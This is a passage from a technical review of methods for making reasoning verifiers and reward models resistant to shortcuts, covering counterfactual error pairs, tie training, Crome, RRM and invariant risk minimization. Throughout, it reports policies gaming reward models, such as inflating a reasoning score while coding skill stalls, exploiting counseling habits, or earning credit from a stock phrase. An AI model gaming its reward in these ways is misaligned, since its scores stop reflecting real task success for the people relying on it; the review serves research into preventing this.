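| 4 | So the gardener is not at work. | So the gardener is at work. | Invalid |

The corrupted step treats "exactly one" as "both or neither". Steps 3 and 4 apply their rules correctly, but Chi and Wang label them invalid because they rest on a false step.

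If someone changes one number in the middle of a solution and leaves the rest alone, a verifier can detect the mismatch without checking any reasoning. Recomputing the later steps from the changed number removes this clue. Everything after the error then agrees with it, so the verifier has to detect that the wrong step doesn't follow from the steps before it and the rules. This targets the tendency to check only whether a solution is consistent with itself.

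The last stage turns both chains into ordinary language. The two versions use the same background story, names and wording for each fact, so that they differ mainly in their reasoning.

The full training set contains 20,000 examples and 11 types of error. About 54% confuse logical connectives, as in the café example. Another 21% break the structure of the argument, though the step's conclusion may be true. Such a step may apply a rule backwards, use a fact the argument hasn't established yet, argue in a circle, or repeat an earlier step.

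During training, the PRM reads the argument so far and a candidate step. It learns from a pairwise ranking loss, which encourages it to score valid steps above invalid ones. A common loss of this kind is

L = −log σ(s₊ − s₋),

where s₊ and s₋ are the scores of the better and worse examples and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the better example is ahead by 2.

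### Choosing among eight answers

Chi and Wang tested their PRMs mainly by best-of-8 selection on seven logical reasoning benchmarks. An untrained base model wrote eight answers to each question, and the PRM picked the answer with the highest minimum step score.

| How the answer was chosen | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model as scorer | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| Best scorer trained on other data | 0.575 | 0.610 |
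| PRM trained on counterfactual pairs | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| Most common answer | 0.574 | 0.540 |

The PRMs clearly improved on the base models, but their lead over the best alternative scorer was only 0.016 for Llama and 0.005 for Qwen. For Llama, it is unclear whether the PRM beat majority voting. The paper gives 0.574 as the average for majority voting, but the seven scores listed beside it average 0.609, which is higher than the PRM's 0.591. On one of the seven benchmarks, majority voting scores higher than a perfect selector, which is impossible if both chose from the same answers.

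The transfer to mathematics was weak. On ProcessBench, the Llama model's average score rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. That is well below the scores of the Qwen team's PRMs, although those were trained on much more mathematical data and started from different models. Still, the increase shows that training on puzzles can somewhat improve a model's ability to find errors in mathematics.

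The pairs are also a demanding test. Chi and Wang gave five general-purpose language models 100 arguments of 7 to 10 steps. Gemini 3.1 did best, classifying 94% of steps correctly and finding the first error in 83% of arguments. GPT-5 classified 87% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 58% of arguments.

Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the range of errors in open-ended reasoning and that the method best suits subjects with an explicit logical form. They also call for tests on more tasks and model families.

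These tests are also limited because no policy was trained against the PRMs. Reranking a base model's answers and classifying steps both use fixed or nearly fixed data, so they provide little evidence about which errors a policy could exploit.

A related approach labels the steps of solutions instead of planting errors in them, so it doesn't need templates. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) translates each step into logic and checks it with Z3, an automated reasoning program. It also uses Isabelle, a proof assistant, for school-level mathematics problems. This approach could catch errors that no template contains, but only where the translation into logic is reliable.

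### Wrong answers as the contrast

A corrupted step is one source of contrast. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, use wrong final answers instead. They label a step by asking how far it moves a language model towards the correct answer and away from plausible wrong ones:

label = [log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − average over wrong answers B of [log p(B | q, s) − log p(B | q)].

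Here q is the question, s is the step, A is the correct answer, and p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer.

If a step raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of a wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.05, its label is log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39. If the step instead doubles both probabilities, for example because its confident tone makes every answer look more likely, the label is zero.

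The wrong answers are hard negatives, which closely resemble correct answers. Lee and colleagues sample four wrong answers from the model. When a question is so easy that the model keeps answering correctly, they create wrong answers by changing an operator or a sign.

They labelled 80,000 solutions this way and trained a PRM with 4 billion parameters. The method took 16% as long as Monte Carlo labelling and generated 2% as much text. The average ProcessBench score rose from 27.7 to 34.6. On the simpler task of telling correct steps from incorrect ones, AUROC rose only from 0.759 to 0.765.

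| Parts of the label used | AUROC for steps | Best-of-8 accuracy on MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer only | 0.419 | 41.6% |
| Wrong answers only | 0.725 | 40.8% |
| Both | 0.765 | 50.4% |

With the correct answer alone, the PRM ranked wrong steps above right ones more than half the time. Lee and colleagues call this reward hacking, but they didn't train a policy, so it is better described as a flaw in the labels. They note that they tested the method only for choosing among finished solutions.

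The full label still measures progress towards an answer rather than whether the step is valid. A step that states the correct answer with no argument would make that answer far more likely, so it would earn a very high label. Monte Carlo labels have the same problem. Training on a contrast between answers can therefore teach a PRM to recognize helpful steps without teaching it to check that they are justified.

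### Learning from wrong verdicts

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained generative verifiers to read two to five programs and, without running them, pick the only one that passed every test. Each verifier's negative examples were its own mistakes.

They compared two ways of training the verifier. With GRPO, it learns from both right and wrong verdicts, so training makes the reasoning behind a wrong verdict less likely. With RAFT, it imitates only the responses that ended in a right verdict. GRPO led by about 12.6 percentage points on average at all three model sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Learning from wrong verdicts also stabilized the larger models, whose training reward levelled off or fell without it.

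The benefit of training with negative examples mostly disappeared when wrong programs were harder to tell from correct ones. In the training data, every wrong program failed at least half of its tests, but one evaluation set used wrong programs that passed 70% to 90% of theirs. On that set, the largest verifier picked the correct program 66.8% of the time when trained with negative examples and 65.2% without them. The two methods also did about equally well at ranking all the programs in the set from best to worst.

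A proof with a subtle error is more like a program that passes 80% of its tests than one that passes 20%. The result suggests that learning from mistakes doesn't by itself teach a verifier to spot errors subtler than those in its training data. Because all the training lists were easy, the result can't show whether harder examples would have helped.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues use how well a verifier ranks programs to estimate how useful it would be as a reward. They argue that training a policy is expensive and gives noisy results, since some models improve even with random rewards. This is a good reason to include control runs, but ranking can't replace a test in which a policy trains against the verifier, because the ranked programs came from models that had never done so. In one evaluation set, they modified programs to mislead the verifier, and GRPO held up better than RAFT. However,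 they chose the modifications in advance, whereas a policy can keep changing its programs in response to the reward.

### What a pair can and can't teach

Training on counterfactual pairs teaches a verifier to respond to the errors introduced by the edits. The pairs from Chi and Wang should make a PRM more sensitive to misused connectives and missing premises. Some of their templates may also target known exploits. For example, Chi and Wang label a repeated step as invalid, which could discourage a policy from padding its solutions with restatements.

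The pairs do less about features that both examples share. Suppose a PRM's score is a weighted sum of features, and it trains on the ranking loss given above. The update to the weight of feature j is proportional to

f_j(better) − f_j(worse).

A ranking loss compares the two examples in a pair, so if they have the same length, it gives the PRM no reason to start favoring long steps, but it also leaves any existing preference for them in place. Ordinary classification on the same pair tends to reduce the weight on length, because a given length appears equally often with both labels and relying on it causes errors. Features share parameters in a neural network, so length won't be separated this cleanly from other features, but a ranking loss on matched pairs still doesn't directly train the PRM to ignore length.

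One remedy is to add edits that shouldn't affect the score. *RelPRM* (2026), a method for training PRMs that judge reasoning about images, uses a program to verify two kinds of edits. If an edit changes whether a step is true, the PRM must rank the two versions correctly. If it doesn't, the score must stay stable. The method also includes a control, a PRM trained on the same paired inputs and labels without these requirements, to separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of having more data.

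The templates also don't cover every kind of error. A chain of logical rules contains no misread diagrams, false theorems or arithmetic slips, and Joshi and He's results suggest that heavy training on one kind of error can even make a verifier less sensitive to others. Unlike a learned adversary, which can generate new errors, a fixed list of templates can't adapt.

Both solutions in each training pair are complete attempts at the problem, so the pairs leave out empty and off-topic answers, which may be the most serious omission. None of Chi and Wang's 11 error types resembles a failure to attempt the problem, so nothing in the training would clearly teach a PRM to reject the empty sentence that the Qwen PRM gave full marks. Their PRMs also look for the first wrong step and rely on the lowest step score, as the Qwen PRM did in that run.

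### Training a policy on the result

No one appears to have published a test that trains a policy against a PRM built from first-error pairs like those of Chi and Wang. Two related methods have been used in some form of policy training.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, deal with a single shortcut, length. They found that making a step longer without changing its meaning raised a PRM's score. Their correction doesn't train the PRM on edited pairs. It estimates how much of the score comes from length and removes that part:

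corrected score = (r − c) × σ(b) − αℓ.

Here r is the PRM's score, b is the output of a second network that learns to track length, ℓ is the length of the step, and c and α are constants. The "counterfactual" is the score the step would get for its length alone. When PRMs chose among 16 solutions from a Llama model, the correction raised average accuracy from 57.9% to 61.5% and made the chosen solutions 41% shorter.

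Zheng and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, once with an ordinary PRM and once with the corrected version. The corrected PRM led to higher accuracy on MATH500 and shorter outputs. The comparison has a proper control, but the paper reports how well the policies performed, not whether the PRM's score and true accuracy diverged during training. The shorter outputs are also partly expected, since the formula subtracts points for length.

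The closest test of contrastive training is *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A language model wrote the reasoning behind a program, then an improved version and a degraded one, which might contain a factual error or a gap in the logic. Fan and colleagues trained a reward model to score the better version in each pair higher, using the ranking loss given above.

Results on fixed data were mixed. The 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the better reasoning in 62.6% of 219 manually checked pairs, compared with 53.8% before training and 63.7% for GPT-4-Turbo. It scored 99.8% on the mathematics part of RewardBench, but Wu and colleagues showed that the format of the answer alone identifies the correct response in that benchmark.

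Fan and colleagues also checked whether the reward model had merely learned the style of the language model that wrote its training pairs. When a second model wrote half of the training pairs, accuracy on the 219 test pairs fell from 62.6% to 55.3%. They suggest that the mixture of styles made the signal noisier. The original reward model may also have had an advantage on this test, because the same language model wrote all of its training data and the reasoning in the 219 pairs.

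They then used GRPO to train a coding policy with 7 billion parameters. In one run, the reward was a simple sum:

reward = correct format (0 or 1) + passes all tests (0 or 1) + reasoning score (0 to 1).

The reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within the first 50 steps, while performance on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, stagnated. By the standard of a closed-loop test, the reward model failed, even though it was trained only on contrasts between better and worse reasoning.

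Adding the scores together made this failure easier. A program that failed its tests could earn 2 points if its reasoning scored 1.0, the same as a working program whose reasoning scored 0. When every program in a group failed, the reasoning score could be the only learning signal.

In the main version of the method, the reasoning score counts only if the program passes every test. A failing program can earn at most 1 point, and a working one earns between 2 and 3. When a policy was trained this way, its reasoning score rose slowly and the policy kept improving. Its final average on the coding benchmarks was 58.5%, compared with 54.9% for a policy trained without the reasoning score. The same reward model also raised a mathematics policy's average from 48.0% to 51.5%.

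These gains show that a contrastively trained reward model can be useful when a program controls when its score counts, but not that the contrastive training made it harder to exploit. When Fan and colleagues replaced it with another reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the policy did worse, but they kept the test requirement in place and the two models differed in size and training data. To isolate the effect of the contrastive pairs, an experimenter would have to train the same reward model with and without them, train a policy against each version without the test requirement, and compare how long each policy's true performance keeps improving.

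## Does counterfactual training of reward models reduce hacking by the policies trained on them?

Most of the evidence comes from reward models that compare whole responses. It bears only indirectly on verifiers of reasoning, because these models learn from preferences, mostly between answers to general instructions. A high score means that people would probably like the response, not that its argument is valid. But researchers have taken this work further than the work on step-level pairs by also training policies on the resulting rewards.

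### What preference data can't show

In *RRM* (2024), short for "robust reward model", Liu, Xiong and colleagues used a causal graph to describe the problem. A prompt and two responses determine a signal S, which captures how much better one response serves the prompt than the other. The responses alone determine an artifact A, such as a difference in length or formatting. The preference label depends on S and may also depend on A.

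Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary preference data can't always show whether a reward model relies on an artifact. Their proof uses the extreme case in which the artifact, A, is perfectly correlated with the intended signal, S. If the two are always equal, for example, a reward model that predicts preferences with σ(2S) ignores the artifact, while one that uses σ(S + A) relies on it for half the score. Both make the same prediction for every training pair, so no amount of this data can distinguish them.

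Real correlations are weaker, but more data may still not help. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In a simplified linear version, the policy generally comes to rely on a spurious feature if preferred responses have more of it on average, or if it correlates with a feature that matters. Adding pairs from the same source makes the estimate of that reliance more precise but does not remove the reliance.

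These two effects cancel out if the labels depend only on the genuine features and follow the logistic formula that DPO assumes. The shortcut therefore persists mainly when it carries information about the labels that the model can't get from the genuine features.

### Pairing responses with the wrong prompts

Liu and colleagues tried to weaken the artifacts by shuffling the dataset twice, so that each prompt came with its own two responses and four written for other prompts. They then used a simple rule to label the 15 possible pairs of these six responses.

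| Responses written for this prompt | Label | Pairs per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Original preference | 1 |
| One | That response wins | 8 |
| Neither | Tie | 6 |

If the prompt asks for the capital of Peru, a one-word answer now beats a long, neatly formatted essay on gardening. Two essays on gardening tie, even if one is much longer. Many of the new pairs were too easy to be useful, so the researchers kept only those that an ordinary reward model had predicted poorly. This left 2.4 million training examples, including the original 700,000.

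They also claim to prove that training on this data removes the artifact's influence on the label, which is too strong. The original pairs are still in the data, and the preferred response is longer in about 60% of them. None of the new pairs compares two attempts at the same question. A flexible model could therefore learn to ignore length in off-topic responses but still favor longer responses when both are on topic, as they usually are during policy training.

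The table shows the accuracy of two reward models built on Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on RewardBench.

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Difficult chat | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on reasoning, the category most relevant to verifiers, fell by four points. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. The new pairs may also have trained the model to give more weight to relevance, and a wrong solution can be as relevant as a right one.

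They then used each reward model to choose the best of 8 or 64 responses and train policies with DPO. For DPO, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy was trained on these pairs for at most two epochs. AlpacaEval-2 measured how often the resulting responses beat GPT-4's. Each cell gives the win rate adjusted for length, then the unadjusted rate.

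| Policy | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 8 | 36.87%; 50.14% | 47.68%; 53.19% |
| Best of 64 | 40.52%; 57.62% | 62.82%; 63.03% |
| DPO | 33.46%; 41.07% | 52.49%; 43.31% |

With DPO, the improvement was 19 points with the length adjustment but only about two without it. The unadjusted figure probably understates the gain, because judges tend to favor long responses and the RRM policy wrote shorter ones. Even so, much of the improvement seems related to length. A reward model that only separates length from quality reached 48.29% on the adjusted measure and scored slightly higher than RRM on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

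The ties contributed little. Without them, the adjusted win rate fell from 52.49% to 51.73%, while the MT-Bench score rose from 8.31 to 8.44.

In a separate test, the researchers planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses, then trained both reward models again. They put the same phrase in front of a random share of new responses. RRM's best-of-N choices contained the phrase less often than the ordinary model's, even though the augmentation was not designed to target it.

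### Upgraded and degraded answers

RRM's new pairs differ in topic, so they can't teach the reward model what makes one relevant answer better than another. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called Crome. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identifies the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factuality or relevance. It then rewrites answers to change one attribute at a time and as little else as possible. The reward model learns to score an improved answer above the original and a degraded one below it.

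The rewriting may also change features that shouldn't matter, such as making an answer about vaccines longer as well as clearer. Crome therefore attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question, perhaps about chess, and labels them a tie, which doesn't require anyone to list those features in advance. It does the same with pairs from the original dataset.

If s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the two answers, the loss for a tie is

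L = −½ [log σ(s₁ − s₂) + log σ(s₂ − s₁)].

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome with three base models and two types of reward model. In all six combinations, Crome had the highest reasoning score and the highest RewardBench average, which was between 1.1 and 5.5 points above RRM's. In the pairwise version with Gemma-2-9B, reasoning accuracy was 85.88% with ordinary training, 87.27% with RRM and 94.39% with Crome. RRM also beat ordinary training on reasoning in five of the six combinations, so its earlier loss there isn't inherent to the method. These models used a different preference dataset.

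Formatting reveals the correct answers in RewardBench's mathematics part, so the version altered by Wu and colleagues is a useful second test. The Gemma-based Crome model did better than the others on 21 of that version's 23 types of alteration. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to the original benchmark, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so much of Crome's lead on the altered responses reflects its higher accuracy on the original ones.

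The paper's main policy tests used best-of-N selection. In one, Gemma-2-9B wrote several responses to each of 2,985 prompts, Crome and an ordinary reward model each picked one response per prompt, and GPT-4 compared the picks.

| N | Crome's pick won | Ordinary model's pick won | Tie | Crome's share of wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
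| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Crome clearly made better choices, but this test doesn't show that its advantage increases with optimization. Without ties, it won about two thirds of the comparisons at every N. Its lead in percentage points grew with N only because there were fewer ties. Srivastava and colleagues interpret the results at larger N differently, as evidence that Crome resists rare artifacts, which are more likely to turn up among many samples.

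A test with harmful prompts supports that claim better. The responses Crome picked complied with harmful requests less often, and the gap widened as N rose, while the rate of refusals on harmless prompts was similar. Crome also did better at every N on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers. This test is the closest to using a verifier, although it checks only the final answer.

Ties mattered more in Crome than in RRM. Every version of Crome with ties was more robust than the version trained only on upgraded and degraded answers. Ties using unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench average. On the altered benchmark, the best results came from ties made by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse one's style.

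### Which ties help?

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues explain why training on ties can work. In each tie, they pair two equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature and choose the "winner" at random. The feature doesn't predict the winner in these pairs, so relying on it increases the loss. The genuine features are the same in both responses, so the ties don't directly affect the weights of those features.

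In the simplest version of their linear model, the reliance that remains is at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)v)

times its original size. Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ measures how much the spurious features vary within those pairs, and v measures how much they vary within the ties. If a quarter of the data are ties and v is five times λ, at most 37.5% of the original reliance remains.

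They also trained a language model with DPO to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as the building's age were only correlated with quality. When that correlation was reversed, adding ties raised accuracy from 64.2% to 86.7%. Accuracy on data like the training data stayed at about 92%.

Not every tie is equally useful. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, derive the effect of adding a single tie to the training data of a linear policy. The reduction in spurious reliance is proportional to

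tanh(m / 2) × a,

where m is the difference between the rewards that the policy implicitly assigns to the two responses, and a measures whether correcting this difference also reduces the policy's overall reliance on spurious features. If the policy already treats the responses as equal, m is zero and the tie has no effect. A tie can even increase spurious reliance, because correcting one feature may lead the policy to put more weight on another.

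Calculating a is resource-intensive and requires a way to measure spurious reliance. But if the differences between tied responses follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m × tanh(m / 2). This benefit is about 12 times as large for a tie with m = 2 as for one with m = 0.5. The practical rule is to train on the ties that the current policy gets most wrong.

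In the linear experiments, 100 ties chosen this way worked as well as about 300 random ones. The researchers then trained Llama-3.2-1B on two tasks and reversed the spurious correlation in the test data. On the hotel task, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In the other task, the safer of two responses was always the better one, and in the training data it usually also contained more emojis. Accuracy there was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

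These results support the theory under controlled conditions, where the experimenters knew which features were spurious and could change them without affecting quality. *Selective Tie Learning* does not settle how to build reliable ties for ordinary preference data. For a verifier of reasoning, two differently worded versions of the same proof would be a natural tie, but someone would have to check that the rewording hadn't made a step invalid.

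### Does the rewriting model change only what it should?

Crome assumes that the language model can identify which attributes matter and can change one without changing the others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tested the second assumption in *RATE* while developing a way to measure what reward models respond to.

They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. In one example, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would suggest that the reward model penalized the initial vowel. But when GPT-4o rewrote the text again to restore the vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the typos had caused the difference.

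Reber and colleagues therefore compare the first rewrite with the second and leave out the original. If GPT-4o makes the same unwanted changes in both directions, and these changes only add to or subtract from the reward, their effects cancel.

Crome provides some of the protection of rewriting twice without a second rewrite. An upgraded answer beats the original and a degraded one loses to it, so typo corrections made in both kinds of rewrite appear in winners and losers alike. This doesn't protect against changes that depend on whether the language model is improving or degrading the answer. If it lengthens answers when improving them and shortens them when degrading them, the longer answer wins in both kinds of pair. The unrelated-question ties discourage a general preference for length, but like RRM's ties, they don't compare two relevant answers to the same question.

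Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that changing a genuine attribute can also change a spurious one. Their theoretical guarantee assumes perfect edits in which spurious attributes don't depend on genuine ones, so it doesn't cover the longer, clearer answer about vaccines.

It is harder to test whether the language model picks the right attributes. Replacing Gemini with the smaller Gemma-3-27B lowered the RewardBench average from 87.84% to 85.15%, still above RRM's 82.53%. Crome therefore doesn't depend on one particular model, though a better one seems to help. The experiment can't reveal attributes that both language models missed.

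Training on ties has the same limit. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong forum post about the tie-training paper, considered what happens if nobody can observe true quality and a careful assessment has to stand in for it. The respondent conceded that ties can't improve a model beyond that assessment, although they can reduce its reliance on cruder cues. Careful assessments of reasoning can still be wrong, as GPT-5's often were on Chi and Wang's corrupted arguments. If a language model overlooks an error and labels a flawed proof and a sound one as a tie, the verifier learns to ignore the error.

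### How much optimization did the reward models face?

None of the three methods went through a long reinforcement learning run in these experiments.

| Method | Optimization | Measure of quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RRM | Best of 8 and 64; DPO for up to two epochs | AlpacaEval-2 for both; MT-Bench for DPO only |
| Crome | Best-of-N, with N up to 32 in the GPT-4 comparison | GPT-4's preferences, correct answers on GSM8K, compliance with harmful requests |
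| Selective Tie Learning | DPO on fixed pairs | Accuracy with the spurious correlation reversed |

These tests couldn't have revealed a collapse that occurs only under stronger optimization, because best-of-64 moves the output distribution only about 3.2 nats from the starting policy. Even the ordinary reward model's win rates in the RRM experiments rose between N = 8 and N = 64. The comparison shows that RRM picks better responses, but not that it would withstand more optimization than the ordinary model.

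DPO changes the policy, but the reward model in the RRM experiments scored only responses from the starting policy. If the policy had developed a new exploit during training, the reward model would not have scored or reinforced it. Selective Tie Learning had no separate reward model to exploit. Its test measured whether the policy preferred the right response in a given pair, not what the policy would write if it were trained to raise a score.

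In robotics, *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) combined counterfactual training with reinforcement learning. It trained a reward model on failed attempts at five tabletop tasks, then trained robot policies on three of those tasks. A small amount of this data improved the reward model, whether the failures came from guided robot movements, videos of people or simulation. Adding more didn't consistently help. A robot arm has far fewer ways to mislead a reward model than a language model does, so these results are weak evidence about policies that generate text.

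Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test on text in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model with a variant of GRPO for 200 steps, or about 100,000 responses. The counseling policy's score kept rising on a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, but its score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. A creative-writing policy also got worse, and by the end almost all its stories contained the word "galactic".

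Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counseling reward model. A language model had identified the habits the policy was exploiting, such as asking several questions at once. For each prompt, the researchers paired a high-scoring response that had none of these habits with another that had at least one. They added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model.

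When a policy was trained on the new reward model, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the habits it exploited were new. The reward model's test-set accuracy had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and did not indicate which exploits would come next.

This training was contrastive but not strictly counterfactual, because the two responses in each pair answered the same prompt but could differ in many ways besides the unwanted habit. There were also no ties to discourage reliance on those other differences. RRM or Crome might do better in the same test, but their published results don't show whether they would.

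## Can invariant risk minimization and related methods remove the shortcuts?

Counterfactual training requires a person or a model to decide which edits to make. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant to find shortcuts without that decision, by comparing data from several sources. If a feature predicts correctness better in one source than in another, IRM treats it as a shortcut and discourages the model from using it.

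### Environments and the penalty

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call each source an environment. In their example, 80% of the cows in photographs from one country stand in green pastures, compared with 90% in photographs from another. The difference shows that greenness is an unreliable sign of a cow. Researchers usually pool and shuffle their data before training, which hides this difference.

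IRM divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ as the average error in environment e, the objective is to

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, provided that w is the best classifier for Φ in every environment.

If Φ encodes only greenness, the best classifier for the second set of photographs is more confident than the best one for the first, so no single w satisfies the condition. One classifier can be the best for both sets if Φ encodes the animal's shape instead.

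This objective has two levels, because every change to Φ means finding the best classifier again in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, IRMv1, in which Φ produces the final score and w is a single number that multiplies it:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

If scaling all the scores slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the gradient there isn't zero, and this adds a penalty to the loss. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

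### A cue in two sources of solutions

The same reasoning applies to the earlier grader that looked only for the phrase "we can check that". Suppose half of its training solutions now come from one language model and half from another. The phrase appears in 80% of the first model's correct solutions and 20% of its wrong ones, and in 90% of the second model's correct solutions and 10% of its wrong ones.

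Ordinary training on the pooled data teaches the grader that a solution with the phrase has an 85% chance of being correct. As a score in log-odds, that is log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73. The score is too confident for the first source and too cautious for the second, so the gradients are

1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.087 and 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087.

Their squares add up to 0.015, so with λ = 1,000 the penalty is 15. Using the phrase lowers the combined error of the two sources by only 0.54, so IRM reduces the weight on the phrase almost to zero.

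IRM would keep a feature such as "each step follows from the previous ones" if it predicted correctness equally well in both sources, but whether it does depends on the labels. Monte Carlo labels partly reflect how often the labelling model recovers from wrong steps, and stronger models recover more often. If each source used a different labelling model, validity would predict the labels better in one source than in the other, and IRM would penalize the verifier for checking validity.

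The shortcut's correlation with correctness also has to differ between the sources. If the phrase matched correctness 80% of the time in both, the penalty wouldn't discourage the verifier from relying on it. Splitting one dataset at random doesn't help, since both halves contain the same correlations, and Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create new shortcuts.

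### Colored digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits colored red or green. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers reversed 25% of the labels at random, so a model that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Color matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in the test environment.

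| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |

IRM removed most of the reliance on color, although no one specified that color was the shortcut. It also lowered accuracy in the training environments by nearly 17 points. A developer who compared two verifiers on more data from the training sources would pick the one that relied on the shortcut.

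The table also shows that an invariant model can be only as good as its remaining features. A model that ignores its input is perfectly invariant, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, but it is useless. If a verifier can't check a difficult proof, removing the shortcuts won't teach it to. It may then give every attempt nearly the same score, which leaves a policy trained with GRPO little to learn from.

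Ordinary training may also work. Whether a solution is correct depends only on the question and the solution, so a perfect checker would make no errors on data from any source. Arjovsky and colleagues expect ordinary training to work well in this situation, given a capable enough model and data from many environments. Current verifiers are far from perfect checkers, so cues are still useful to them.

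### How many sources are enough?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which some features have the same relation to the label in every environment and others, which they call environmental, do not. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so any failure would be due to the method, not a shortage of examples.

In the linear case, the result depends on a simple count. IRM finds the best invariant predictor if

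E > dₑ,

where E is the number of training environments and dₑ is the number of dimensions in which the environmental features vary. Otherwise, its solution relies on environmental features. Some predictors that use nothing else can even have a lower training error than the invariant one. Colored MNIST has one such feature, color, and two environments, which fits the rule even though the networks in that experiment weren't linear.

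A verifier faces many more possible shortcuts. Length, tone, headings, repeated steps and the placement of the answer could each correlate with correctness to a different degree in each source. If there were 50 independent features like these, the rule would require at least 51 sources with suitably different correlations. More solutions from the same ten models wouldn't meet this requirement.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can contain the shortcut and still nearly minimize the penalized objective and behave almost exactly like the invariant predictor on training data. Once the environmental features move far enough from their training values, this predictor gives the same answers as ordinary training on nearly all inputs. If the correlations are also reversed, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem shows only that such predictors exist. Training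 may not find one, but no test on data like the training data could rule that out.

### A penalty that overlooks the cue

Arjovsky and colleagues also asked whether some predictors that aren't invariant might satisfy both parts of their objective, but left the question open. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) addressed the question and argued that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can miss the invariant solution even in simple problems.

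A small calculation with squared error shows how. Let y be +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. The verifier has a content check c, which matches y in 90% of solutions, and the phrase u, which matches it in 80% of solutions in one source and 90% in the other. The errors of c and u are independent. Consider the score

0.625c + 0.331u.

With squared error, the penalty is zero when the average of the squared score equals the average of the score times y. Here, both averages are 0.5 + 0.331m, where m is the share of solutions in which the phrase matches y minus the share in which it doesn't. Because the averages are equal for every m, the penalty is zero in both sources and would be zero in any other.

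The score that uses the phrase also has a lower squared error (0.30 and 0.24 in the two sources) than the best score based on the content check alone (0.36 in both), so the objective would favor it even with a very large λ.

The phrase never changes the sign of this score, so a test that only counts right and wrong verdicts wouldn't reveal the problem. A policy trained with GRPO could still exploit the phrase, because among answers that all fail the content check, one with the phrase scores −0.29 and the others score −0.96.

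In this example, the loophole exists only if the content check matches correctness more than about 85% of the time. Digit shape in Colored MNIST matched the labels only 75% of the time, so IRM's success there is weak evidence of how it would perform on tasks with cleaner labels.

It is also unclear whether these methods are worth the added complexity. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, reported in 2021 that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as IRM and similar methods on a collection of image benchmarks.

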